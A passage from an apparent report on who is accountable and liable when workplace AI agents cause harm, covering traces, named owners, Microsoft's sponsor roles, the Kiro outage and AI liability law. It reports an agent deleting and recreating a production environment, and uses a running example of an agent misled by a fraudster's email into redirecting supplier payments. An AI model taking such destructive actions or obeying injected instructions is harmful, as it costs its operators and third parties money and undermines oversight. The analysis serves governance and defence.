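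One option is not to store the content. Mishra and Sharad's event records include the person, the agent, the tool, the type of action and the item affected, but not the text of requests or messages. The furniture company could use such records to find out that Maya's invoice task led to a change of bank details, and which message the agent had opened just before. It could then ask Maya for that message, provided that neither she nor the fraudster had deleted it.

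The company could also redact the text before storing it, removing names, health information and account numbers. Automatic redaction will miss some personal details, and it can remove evidence. If the software replaces every account number with "[redacted]", nobody can tell that the number in the email matches the one in the edit. Replacing each number with a consistent code would be better, because the team could see the match without seeing the number.

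Restricting access helps prevent casual misuse and reading out of curiosity. The way Dante divides access limits what Maya's colleagues can find out about her, but not what the security team can, because the team watches every agent. A stricter arrangement would let the team see the list of actions at any time but require a second person, perhaps from outside the team, to approve opening the text. The system should also log who opened what.

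Deleting traces early limits the damage from a leak or later misuse, but fraud can take a while to surface. If the timber supplier's invoice is due in 30 days and the supplier waits two weeks before complaining, the security team will hear of the problem about six weeks after the change. A company that deleted its traces after 30 days would have nothing to examine. A company could instead keep the list of actions for a year, for example, and the text of requests and messages for three months.

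If the company uses a hash chain, deleting an event would make the chain look tampered with. The company can avoid this by putting only a fingerprint of each text in the chain and storing the text elsewhere, so that deleting the text leaves the chain valid. The software should add random data to each text before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that data along with the text. Otherwise, somebody could work out a short text, such as an account number, by trying possibilities until one matched.

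## Does naming a human owner make anyone accountable?

With a complete trace, the furniture company could show that the supplier-records agent changed the timber supplier's bank details during a task Maya had started. It would still have to decide who is accountable for the change. Dante says its product settles this by giving each agent a named human owner.

### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is precise enough to test a scheme that names human owners. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition also applies to companies,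 since a forum can be as small as one manager.

Bovens divides the process into three stages. Suppose the furniture company's database lists Maya as the owner of her invoice agent, and her manager, the head of accounts, acts as the forum:

| Stage | What has to happen | What the name in the database adds |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Maya explains what she asked the agent to do and why she gave it her login | The manager knows whom to ask |
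| Debating | The manager questions her account, for example by asking why the agent could edit records at all | Nothing |
| Judging | The manager decides whether she acted reasonably, and may clear her, train her or withdraw her access | Nothing |

Naming Maya as the owner doesn't even identify the forum, meaning the people who will question her. If the company hasn't chosen them, she may get a call from the security team, help it reverse the change, and hear no more about it. Her help would be useful, but Bovens wouldn't call it accountability. He also considers openness insufficient, because a company can let its managers read every trace without requiring any of them to.

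Traces help with the first two stages because the manager can compare Maya's account with the records. The third stage depends on the company. In Bovens's view, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The consequences can be informal and can include a reward.

An owner may also answer to several forums with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The head of accounts wants suppliers paid on time, while the security team wants no unapproved software near the accounting system. Maya's ten-minute shortcut may therefore seem enterprising to the head of accounts but reckless to the security team.

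### Who should own Maya's agents?

Maya gave the task, so she is the obvious candidate. She knows what she wanted and can say whether it included new bank details. But she didn't choose the supplier-records agent, doesn't know its permissions and can't change its settings.

The builder of an agent usually understands it better. A colleague in another department set up the supplier-records agent, and she could have restricted which requests it accepts from other agents. The invoice agent came from an outside vendor, whose staff can't be its named owner because they don't work for the furniture company.

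The head of accounts may never have heard of either agent, but she manages the process they were working on, so she can require a second employee to confirm every change of bank details.

The security team can probably cut off an agent faster than anyone else, but it is a poor judge of whether a timber supplier has really changed banks. If it owned every agent, it would also often have to investigate itself.

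The manager of the process seems the best owner for an agent that does regular work in one department, provided the company also records who requested each task. The manager can then answer for the agent's permissions, and Maya for her instructions. Maya should probably own a personal agent that only she uses, once security has approved it.

Naming one person will simplify what happened, whoever the company picks. Outsiders often can't tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes four ways a forum can deal with it: hold the organisation itself to account, start with the person at the top, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest.

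A register with one owner per agent is closer to starting at the top, because one person answers first for everything the agent did. It is sensible for the company to begin an inquiry with that person, but it shouldn't treat the owner's name as the inquiry's conclusion.

### When people leave or share an agent

Suppose the colleague who set up the supplier-records agent left the company in October. The agent has its own account, so it keeps working. Her name is still in the register, but she no longer has any duty to explain the agent or power to change it.

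The company could pass the agent to her manager. That would correct the register, but the manager may not know what the agent does, which other agents use it or why it can edit bank details. A proper handover would include that information and ask the manager to confirm that the company still needs the agent. Switching the agent off until somebody accepts it would be safer still, but the company might then pay suppliers late.

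If purchasing, accounts and the warehouse all use the supplier-records agent, the company could name three owners, but each might assume that another was watching it. One lead owner with a deputy would be clearer.

### Owners and sponsors in Microsoft's system

Microsoft Entra, a widely used system for managing logins and permissions, gives agents their own identities through its Agent ID feature. Agent ID has one of the more detailed public schemes for assigning people to agents. The "owner" handles technical administration, while the "sponsor" is accountable for the agent's business purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. A third role, the "manager", reflects the agent's place in the company's hierarchy. Dante's "owner" is therefore closer to Microsoft's sponsor than to its owner.

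| | Microsoft's owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each agent need one? | No | Yes, at least one | No |
| Change settings and credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-enable it | Yes | No | No |
| Delete it | Yes, even permanently | Yes, but recoverably | No |
| Can a group hold the role? | No | Yes, some kinds of group | No |

Sponsors also request permissions for the agent and explain why it needs them. In a security incident, they may judge whether the agent's behaviour was expected.

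Microsoft's documentation used to list enabling agents as one of a sponsor's powers. Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), part of a log of changes to Microsoft's documents, records new wording in September. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake now has to ask its technical owner or an administrator to restore it. Letting sponsors stop agents but not restart them is sensible, because wrongly stopping an invoice agent might delay some payments by a few hours, while wrongly restarting one could send money to a fraudster.

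The sponsor requirement is less demanding than it sounds. If an employee creates an agent through an application acting for her and names no sponsor, the system makes her the sponsor. The agent then has a sponsor, but nobody has necessarily considered whether she is the right one. A group can also be the sponsor, with the same rights for every member. This helps when someone is on holiday or resigns, but a group of 20 could satisfy the rule without any member thinking that looking after the agent is their job.

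Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that, unless a company sets up automated workflows, a departing sponsor's agents pass to the sponsor's manager. Nobody is notified, and the agents keep their permissions. Microsoft's instructions for those workflows list the transfer as a task an administrator can select, so it may not be automatic, and a company should test this in its own system before relying on it. Either way, the register could name a current employee who doesn't know she is responsible.

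Other safeguards are still in preview, meaning that customers can try them before Microsoft considers them finished. Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy* describes a policy that sends a notice after an agent has been idle for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455. This would remove forgotten agents that are idle, but not one that still edits supplier records every morning. Companies can also require someone to reconfirm periodically that an agent is still needed. In May 2026, Microsoft staff told customers that these reviews were still manual and that more automation would follow.

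A manual review will be hard to sustain at the scale Microsoft expects. In a post introducing Agent ID, Microsoft says a company may have thousands or even millions of agents and concludes that "manual oversight isn't possible". In the same post, it says every agent needs a human sponsor. Both can be true only if the sponsor oversees something broader than individual actions, such as the agent's purpose, permissions and the rules it runs under.

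Maya's invoice agent would have no sponsor at all, because it has no identity in Microsoft's system.

### What a company gains from naming owners

The most immediate benefit of naming an owner is that the security team has someone to call in an emergency. If the team sees an agent editing 40 supplier records on a Sunday, the owner may be able to tell them within minutes whether the edits are planned. Without an owner to call, the team has to risk either interrupting legitimate work or letting a fraud continue.

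An owner also has a reason to limit the agent's permissions. Bovens points out that people who expect to explain themselves later often adjust their conduct in advance. Maya might think harder about giving an agent her full login if she knew the head of accounts would ask about it. The effect depends on what else the company rewards. An owner whose bonus depends on processing invoices quickly may prefer broad permissions because she then has less to approve.

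Finally, somebody has to decide when to retire an agent, because an unused agent with valid credentials remains a way into the company's systems. Microsoft similarly argues that unless people are assigned to an agent, nobody is accountable when it accumulates excessive permissions or needs to be suspended.

Costs can also go unnoticed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that a failed AI coding deployment cost Amazon $1.8 million and escaped attention for nearly five months. An owner who received the monthly bill might have noticed sooner. An automatic spending limit might also have caught the problem sooner, without anyone having to read the bill.

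These benefits are plausible, but evidence for their size is lacking. A useful study would compare similar departments with and without named owners, and measure how quickly each stopped a staged incident and how many unnecessary permissions its agents had after six months.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen when a person is formally responsible for an automated system but has little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest the system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

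One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. The pilots made serious mistakes, but because of automation they had little practice at this kind of flying. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed a system that gave them so little practice and then required them to take over in such difficult conditions.

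Maya could be in a similar position if the company made her answerable for both agents. She would appear in the register, the accounting log and the trace, while the colleague who gave the supplier-records agent its broad permissions might appear in none of them. Software that makes Maya easier to find also makes it more tempting to look no further.

Maya isn't blameless, however, because she chose to connect an unapproved agent to two sensitive systems. Elish's argument is a reason to examine how much control each person had, not to excuse an owner for decisions that were hers.

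The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a deeper problem in 2004, which he called the responsibility gap. He started from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can sufficiently predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience may come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. On that view, neither would be responsible for the behaviour, and the machine can't be held responsible either. Society then has to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

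Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning while in use. An office agent's model usually stays the same between versions, but his argument still partly applies because the agent's actions depend on emails and files its owner hasn't seen. Maya couldn't have predicted that her agent would find the supplier-records agent and pass it her login.

But predicting the exact mistake may be too high a standard. Maya and the head of accounts could both have foreseen that an agent with permission to edit supplier records might edit one wrongly, just as an employer can foresee that a new driver may have an accident without knowing where. Each made a decision about risk that was under her control and can reasonably be asked to justify it.

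Bovens's definition narrows the gap further because it requires somebody to explain and to face judgement, which an employee can agree to do in advance, even for an agent that surprises her. She can be answerable without being guilty. A fair forum might hear her explanation and decide that she did nothing wrong, but it can't do that if the company treats the owner's name as a finding of fault.

### Twenty hours of checking

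An owner can have enough authority and still not have enough time. Suppose Maya's company makes her the owner of 12 agents, each of which takes 200 actions a day, and expects her to spend 30 seconds checking each action:

12 × 200 × 30 seconds = 72,000 seconds = 20 hours

If she can spare one hour a day and spends 30 seconds on each check, she can review 120 of the 2,400 actions. If she picks them at random, she has a 5% chance of seeing a given bad action. Even then, 30 seconds is long enough to read a new account number but not to phone the timber supplier to confirm it.

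Twelve agents may turn out to be a small number. In *One engineer, 50 agents*, Doerrfeld (2026) reports on the team behind Kiro, the coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). At the same invented rate of activity, checking 50 agents would take more than 83 hours a day.

Maya wouldn't need to check every action equally carefully, though, because many only read information. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro's own service, and 96.9% of that agent's tool calls are reads. If the same were true of Maya's 12 agents, about 74 actions a day would remain, and checking them would take 37 minutes. Her agents would probably make more changes than that, since they process invoices, but checking them would still take far less than 20 hours. Checking only the changes would miss some harm, because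 an agent can read the wrong email or expose private data before it edits anything.

The agent in Somarouthu's account also gives its supervisor less to check. One night, it diagnosed a fault and wrote up the evidence in less than 14 minutes, and the engineer on call read the summary and decided what to do. Maya could similarly review one daily list of proposed changes to suppliers' records. She would depend on the agent's summary being accurate, so the list should show the source of each new account number.

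According to *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026), Amazon's top security engineer has argued that human review of AI also breaks down under repetition because people are inconsistent. But removing people from every decision would go too far, because a person who confirms three changes of bank details a week can give each one proper attention.

Even perfect checks on individual actions could miss the problem. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a series of individually authorised steps can produce an outcome nobody approved. Maya's agent was allowed to open her email, ask another agent for help and use her access to the accounting system. An owner who saw those steps one at a time might approve them all. Kurtz and Krawiecka also describe every handover between agents as a potential accountability gap. This fits the moment when Maya's request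 reached an agent that had a different builder and no information about her intentions.

An owner who has no time to check her agents properly provides oversight in name only. This may be worse than having no owner, because executives may take more risks with agents they believe somebody is watching.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro outage

A dispute at Amazon shows how much can depend on whether a person or an agent gets the blame. In mid-December 2025, a service that lets AWS customers analyse their cloud spending went down in one of AWS's regions in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro.

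Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it had determined the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required. A senior AWS employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

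Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It confirmed the interruption, calling it brief and extremely limited, but attributed it to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

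The Financial Times also reported that AWS had suffered at least two outages involving AI tools. Amazon called this claim entirely false, and an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In both accounts of the December outage, Kiro was in use, an engineer had more access than intended, and Amazon introduced mandatory peer review afterwards. The accounts differ mainly on which of these facts to call the cause. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the damage, and that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. But that doesn't make Kiro's involvement a coincidence, as Amazon called it, because an engineer trying to fix a fault might well have chosen something less drastic than deleting everything, and might have hesitated first.

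"User error" is also vague, because the user might be the engineer who let Kiro act or whoever gave the engineer's role too much access. If the engineer didn't know how broad the access was, she was responsible for the agent without knowing enough to control it, which is close to Elish's crumple zone. Amazon's remedy also suggests that the fault wasn't only the engineer's, because peer review changes the process instead of relying on one engineer to be more careful. Amazon was also pressing its developers to use such tools. The Financial Times reported that it had set a target for 80% of them to use AI for coding at least once a week.

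Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in its version of events. The employees who spoke to the newspaper may also have had motives, such as resentment of the target. Without Amazon's internal postmortem, outsiders can't determine what Kiro showed the engineer before it deleted the environment, or whether the engineer approved the deletion.

A similar argument followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should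 have. Amazon again called it a user error. Under Bovens's fourth approach, a forum would also want to hear from whoever was supposed to maintain the wiki and whoever designed the systems that let the error spread.

### What a fair owner needs

A company can fairly hold an owner to account if she had the knowledge to recognise a problem, the time to look for it, and the power to act.

The owner first needs to know that she is the owner. The company should ask her to accept the role, tell her what the agent can do, and tell her when its permissions or the agents it works with change. She also needs access to the agent's traces. Dante says employees can see their own agents, which would help.

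To give owners enough time, the company should limit how many agents each person owns, based on what those agents can do. Twenty agents that summarise meetings may need less attention than one that can change bank details. The company should also count supervising agents as part of the owner's workload. If Maya has to supervise 12 agents on top of a full day of invoices, the company has in effect left them unsupervised.

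The owner also needs the power to narrow an agent's permissions and to stop the agent. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced AI models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants an authorised person to always be able to stop a model mid-task. Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* reports that he also called for tamper-proof activity logs and independent audits. Nadella has something to gain from this advice because Microsoft sells tools for managing agents, but the reasons for being able to stop a model are the same whichever company's product is used.

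Disabling an AI agent may not stop it mid-task. In Microsoft's system, disabling an agent blocks users from reaching it and prevents it from getting new tokens, according to Daily.Entra.News' *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026). This doesn't by itself cancel a token the agent already holds. If that token has eight minutes left and the accounting system doesn't check whether it is still valid, the agent may be able to make many more changes. Stopping the agent mid-task would also require canceling its existing tokens or blocking its calls at a gateway.

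Stopping an agent also has to stop the work it has handed to other agents. If Maya stopped her invoice agent just after it had handed over the job, the supplier-records agent could still change the bank details. With delegation IDs, the company could stop all the work that came from her request without shutting down the supplier-records agent for everyone else.

Some actions will finish before anybody can react. Changing an account number takes an agent seconds, and Maya is unlikely to be watching at 10:42. A brake could still prevent the payment if somebody noticed the change before the invoice fell due. The company would then have to restore the old bank details and look for other changes, because stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. For changes that lead directly to payments, requiring a second person's approval first is more reliable than a brake.

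By these conditions, the furniture company could fairly ask Maya why she connected an unapproved agent and gave it her full access, since she knew she was doing both and could have chosen not to. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for the permissions of the supplier-records agent, which she had never heard of and couldn't restrict. The colleague who set up that agent should explain its permissions, if she still works there. The head of accounts should explain why one employee's login was enough to redirect a supplier's payments.

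## Who is liable in law when a company's agent does harm?

The furniture company can decide which employee has to explain the change of bank details, but it can't decide who pays when an outsider suffers a loss. The company will usually have to pay, whoever its register lists as the agent's owner. The employee may also be liable if she was careless, and so may the developer if it was careless or its product was defective. But an outsider will usually find it easier to sue the company.

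The timber supplier has the simplest claim. If the company pays the supplier's $18,000 invoice to a fraudster's account, it generally still owes the supplier the money, and the supplier doesn't have to prove anything about AI. A court might decide differently if the supplier's poor security had let the fraudster into its email.

### The company and the named owner

In most legal systems, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Lawyers in English-speaking countries call this vicarious liability. An employer usually can't escape liability by showing that it had forbidden the employee's method, as long as she was doing her job. Paying suppliers is Maya's job, so her use of an unapproved agent probably wouldn't excuse the company.

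Vicarious liability requires a person who did something wrong. An AI agent isn't a person, nor is it an "agent" in the legal sense of a person or company with authority to act for another. A claimant would therefore look for a careless human, such as Maya or the colleague who set up the supplier-records agent. The claimant could also argue that the company itself was careless, for example by letting a single login redirect a supplier's payments.

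Naming Maya as the owner doesn't move this liability to her. The register is an arrangement between her and her employer, and the injured outsider never agreed to it. A legislature can make named individuals personally answerable, as British law does for senior managers of banks, but a company can't do so by entering a name in its own software.

Maya can be liable for her own carelessness whether or not she is the owner. People who suffer a loss usually prefer to sue the employer because it has more money and probably insurance. The employer might then try to recover the money from her, but local law may prevent this. California's Labor Code, for example, generally makes employers cover necessary losses that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs.

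### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known early ruling concerns a chatbot that gave a customer wrong information. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page where the rule was that Air Canada gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price, applied for the refund within a week, and didn't get it.

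Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline may not have meant that, but its argument would have been weak even for a human representative, since employers are liable for what their staff say too.

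Rivers ruled that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The two fares listed in the ruling add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so the damages were probably C$10 too low.

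The lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that people programmed in advance. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and an Air Canada employee, not an outside law firm, seems to have argued the airline's case. The ground on which Moffatt won, reasonable reliance on a misleading statement, was also narrow. The timber supplier didn't rely on anything Maya's agents wrote, so it would need a different ground, such as the unpaid debt.

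In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known, because the program only carried out steps he had fixed in advance. This approach is hard to apply to Maya's invoice agent, because no programmer decided that it would call the supplier-records agent.

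A later American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns software that screens job applicants. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant's discrimination claim proceed against Workday, which supplies the software, on the theory that Workday was legally the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. The judge didn't find that Workday had discriminated, but the ruling suggests that a supplier can itself be sued when its product takes over a decision that an employee used to make.

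### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature has since ruled out one defence with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. When a claimant alleges that AI caused harm, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. These words cover the developer and the company, and probably an employee like Maya, who used the agent herself.

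Suppose the furniture company is in California and another agent controls its factory's heating. The agent turns the heating off over a freezing weekend to save money, a pipe bursts, and water ruins $50,000 of stock in the workshop next door. Under AB 316, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the agent made the decision on its own.

But the neighbour doesn't win automatically. California's general rule, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* gives as the existing law, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The neighbour would still have to prove several things:

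- The company was careless, for instance because it gave the agent control of the heating without setting a minimum temperature.
- The agent's action caused the damage. If the pipe was rusty and would have burst anyway, the claim may fail.
- A sensible company could have foreseen this kind of damage.
- The stock was worth $50,000.

The company can also present evidence that others were at fault. If a court found the landlord 20% to blame for neglecting the pipe, the company might recover $10,000 from the landlord.

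A company can't argue that "the AI did it", but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did. This argument, which is close to Matthias's responsibility gap, may restore part of the forbidden defence. It will be stronger the more unusual the behaviour was. After years of published tests of prompt injection, a developer could hardly claim to be surprised that an agent had obeyed a malicious email. The developer would have a better case if the agent had got around a restriction that no tester had seen an agent get around before.

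Labour unions supported an earlier version of the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it. The law is modest because it removes one defence and the injured person must still do most of the work of proving a claim.

### The European Union's rules for companies that use AI

The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers", its term for companies and others that use an AI system in their work. The strictest apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of such a system must follow its instructions, arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. A deployer that uses the system at work must also inform the affected employees.

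These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that installed a recruitment agent in November 2027 could avoid the duties as long as it didn't change the design significantly. But office agents get new models several times a year, and companies and regulators may well disagree about whether a new model is a significant change.

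Maya's invoice agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't on the list. The furniture company would still have a weaker duty, which covers AI in general, to support AI literacy among employees who work with it.

For high-risk systems, naming an owner could help a company comply, but it isn't enough. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It argues that they need to show who reviews the system, what that person can decide, when they must step in, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It also notes that a deployer has to keep only the logs under its control, so a company whose agent runs on a vendor's servers may have little to keep.

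Regulators enforce the AI Act mainly through fines, and a breach doesn't by itself entitle an injured person to compensation. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make compensation claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for liability rules.

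### Claims against the developer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, fills part of that gap. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't comply, the court will presume the product was defective.

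The directive wouldn't help the timber supplier, because it doesn't cover a business's missing payment. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. In the example of the burst pipe, the neighbouring workshop couldn't claim for its stock, because the directive excludes property used only for business. If the water had ruined a family's furniture in the flat below, the family could claim against the developer, provided a defect in the agent had caused the flood.

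Harm caused during a developer's own tests may also fall outside the directive, since a model in testing usually hasn't reached the market. This matters for people like the open-source maintainer in AISI's July exercise, who hadn't bought anything from Anthropic or signed a contract with it.

A proposed American law, the SAFE AI Act, would deal more directly with such cases. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its sponsors in the House of Representatives are a Republican, Celeste Maloy, and two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who had released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill is a discussion draft, and most of its measures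 would take effect only after 18 months.

There is a good argument for making the developer pay, because it can change how the model behaves for every customer, while the furniture company can only limit what its own copy can reach. But full liability for the developer could make the company careless with permissions, and some harm happens only because a customer gave an agent far too much access. "Unintended" would also need a careful definition. Maya didn't intend the change of bank details, but the supplier-records agent did exactly what the other agent requested.

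In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed another bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

For now, the company's contract with its supplier may largely decide which of them bears the loss. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability, sometimes at the fees the customer has paid. If Maya's agent cost $20 a month, her employer could recover almost nothing under such a cap. The cap wouldn't bind someone who never signed the contract.

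### Singapore's advice on accountability

Singapore has published some of the most detailed official advice on dividing responsibility for agents. The government launched its framework in January 2026, and the current version is the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Its starting premise is that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents.

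IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among the leaders who decide what agents may be used for, the teams that build and test them, the security staff and the users, rather than giving it all to one owner. In one of its case studies, the accounting firm PwC names an owner for an agent system that drafts reports. The owner is responsible for appropriate use and proper human supervision, the technical team is responsible for design and monitoring, and employees must check a draft before using it.

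IMDA advises companies to use their contracts with outside parties to settle who is responsible for matters such as security and data protection. It also wants companies to record each delegation of authority to an agent, and to make sure employees can't give agents permissions that the employees don't have themselves.

The framework also suggests ways to check whether people review an agent's proposals carefully before approving them. A company can measure how often reviewers reject or change proposals, and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean that a reviewer approves everything without looking, or that the agent is good. To find out which, a company should occasionally add a proposal it knows to be wrong and see whether the reviewer catches it.

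A court could treat official advice like this as evidence of what a careful company does, even where nobody has to follow it.

### A trace in court

Moffatt's strongest evidence was a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and no evidence of its own about the bereavement fare. Rivers inferred that any such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline, and he accepted Moffatt's figure for the fare. A company with good records is in a better position to contest such a claim, but the same records can help the other side:

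| What the trace shows | How it could help the company | How it could hurt the company |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's email led to the change | Supports a claim against the fraudster or on the company's insurance | The agent could act on a stranger's message without any check |
| An employee approved the change | A person reviewed it | She approved 400 changes that day, in about two seconds each |
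| The agent ignored a clear restriction | Supports a claim against the developer | The company relied on an instruction when it could have blocked the action |
| The security team received earlier alerts about the agent | The company was monitoring it | The company knew of the problem and left the agent running |

The last row may be the most dangerous for a company that buys a product like Dante's and doesn't act on its alerts. The company might otherwise have been able to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, but the alerts may give the claimant written proof that it did. A register of owners could hurt the company in a similar way if it showed that Maya had one hour a day to supervise 12 agents.

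In an American lawsuit, the other side can generally demand relevant records, and a company can't keep a trace secret just by giving it to its lawyers. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting records that may be relevant, even if it would normally delete them after three months under its privacy policy. If it deletes them to keep them from the other side, a federal court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company. In the EU, under the July amendments, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain AI Act documentation through the market regulator, which can request it from the company using the system.

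A claimant's lawyer could present the model's own explanation in a trace as the company's reason for the change, although such explanations can be wrong. The company would need an expert to explain this to the court. It would also have to show that nobody had altered the trace, which would be easier with a signed hash chain.

All this gives a company some reason to keep fewer records. If no rule requires a trace, the company may not face a penalty for not making one. But the timber supplier would have its unpaid invoice, the bank would have a record of the payment, and the agent's vendor might have Maya's request. The company would have to answer their evidence with one line from the accounting log, which lists its own employee.

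## Who else sells such tools, and how far does $10 million go?

A company that wants more than one line from its accounting log has plenty of sellers to choose from. Between mid-June and the start of December 2026, Dante and nine other companies announced a combined $444 million for securing AI agents:

| Date (2026) | Company | Sum | Round | What the product does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | NewCore | $66M | Seed | Gives people and agents their own identities |
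| 20 July | Neo | $100M | Seed and Series A together | Lists the agents on each device and enforces rules on them |
| 3 August | Zenity | $125M | Series C | Secures agents while they run |
| 3 September | AIR | $50M | Not stated | Checks the add-ons and tools that agents use |
| 29 September | Rig | $12M | Seed | Tells an agent from the employee whose account it uses |
| 8 October | Rein | $25M | Series A | Compares each agent's actions with its normal behaviour |
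| 21 October | Ultra | $10M | Seed | Sits between agents and their tools |
| 18 November | Vero | $11M | Seed | Blocks prompts and actions that break company rules |
| 24 November | Dante | $10M | Seed | Traces agents' actions and names an owner |
| 1 December | Mint | $35M | Not stated | Finds agents and blocks risky actions |

A Series A is usually the first large funding round after the seed round, followed by Series B, C and so on. Dante raised about 2% of the total, but much of the rest went to companies at a later stage or to founders with stronger track records. NewCore's chief executive, for example, had already built the cloud security firm Dome9, which Check Point bought in 2018.

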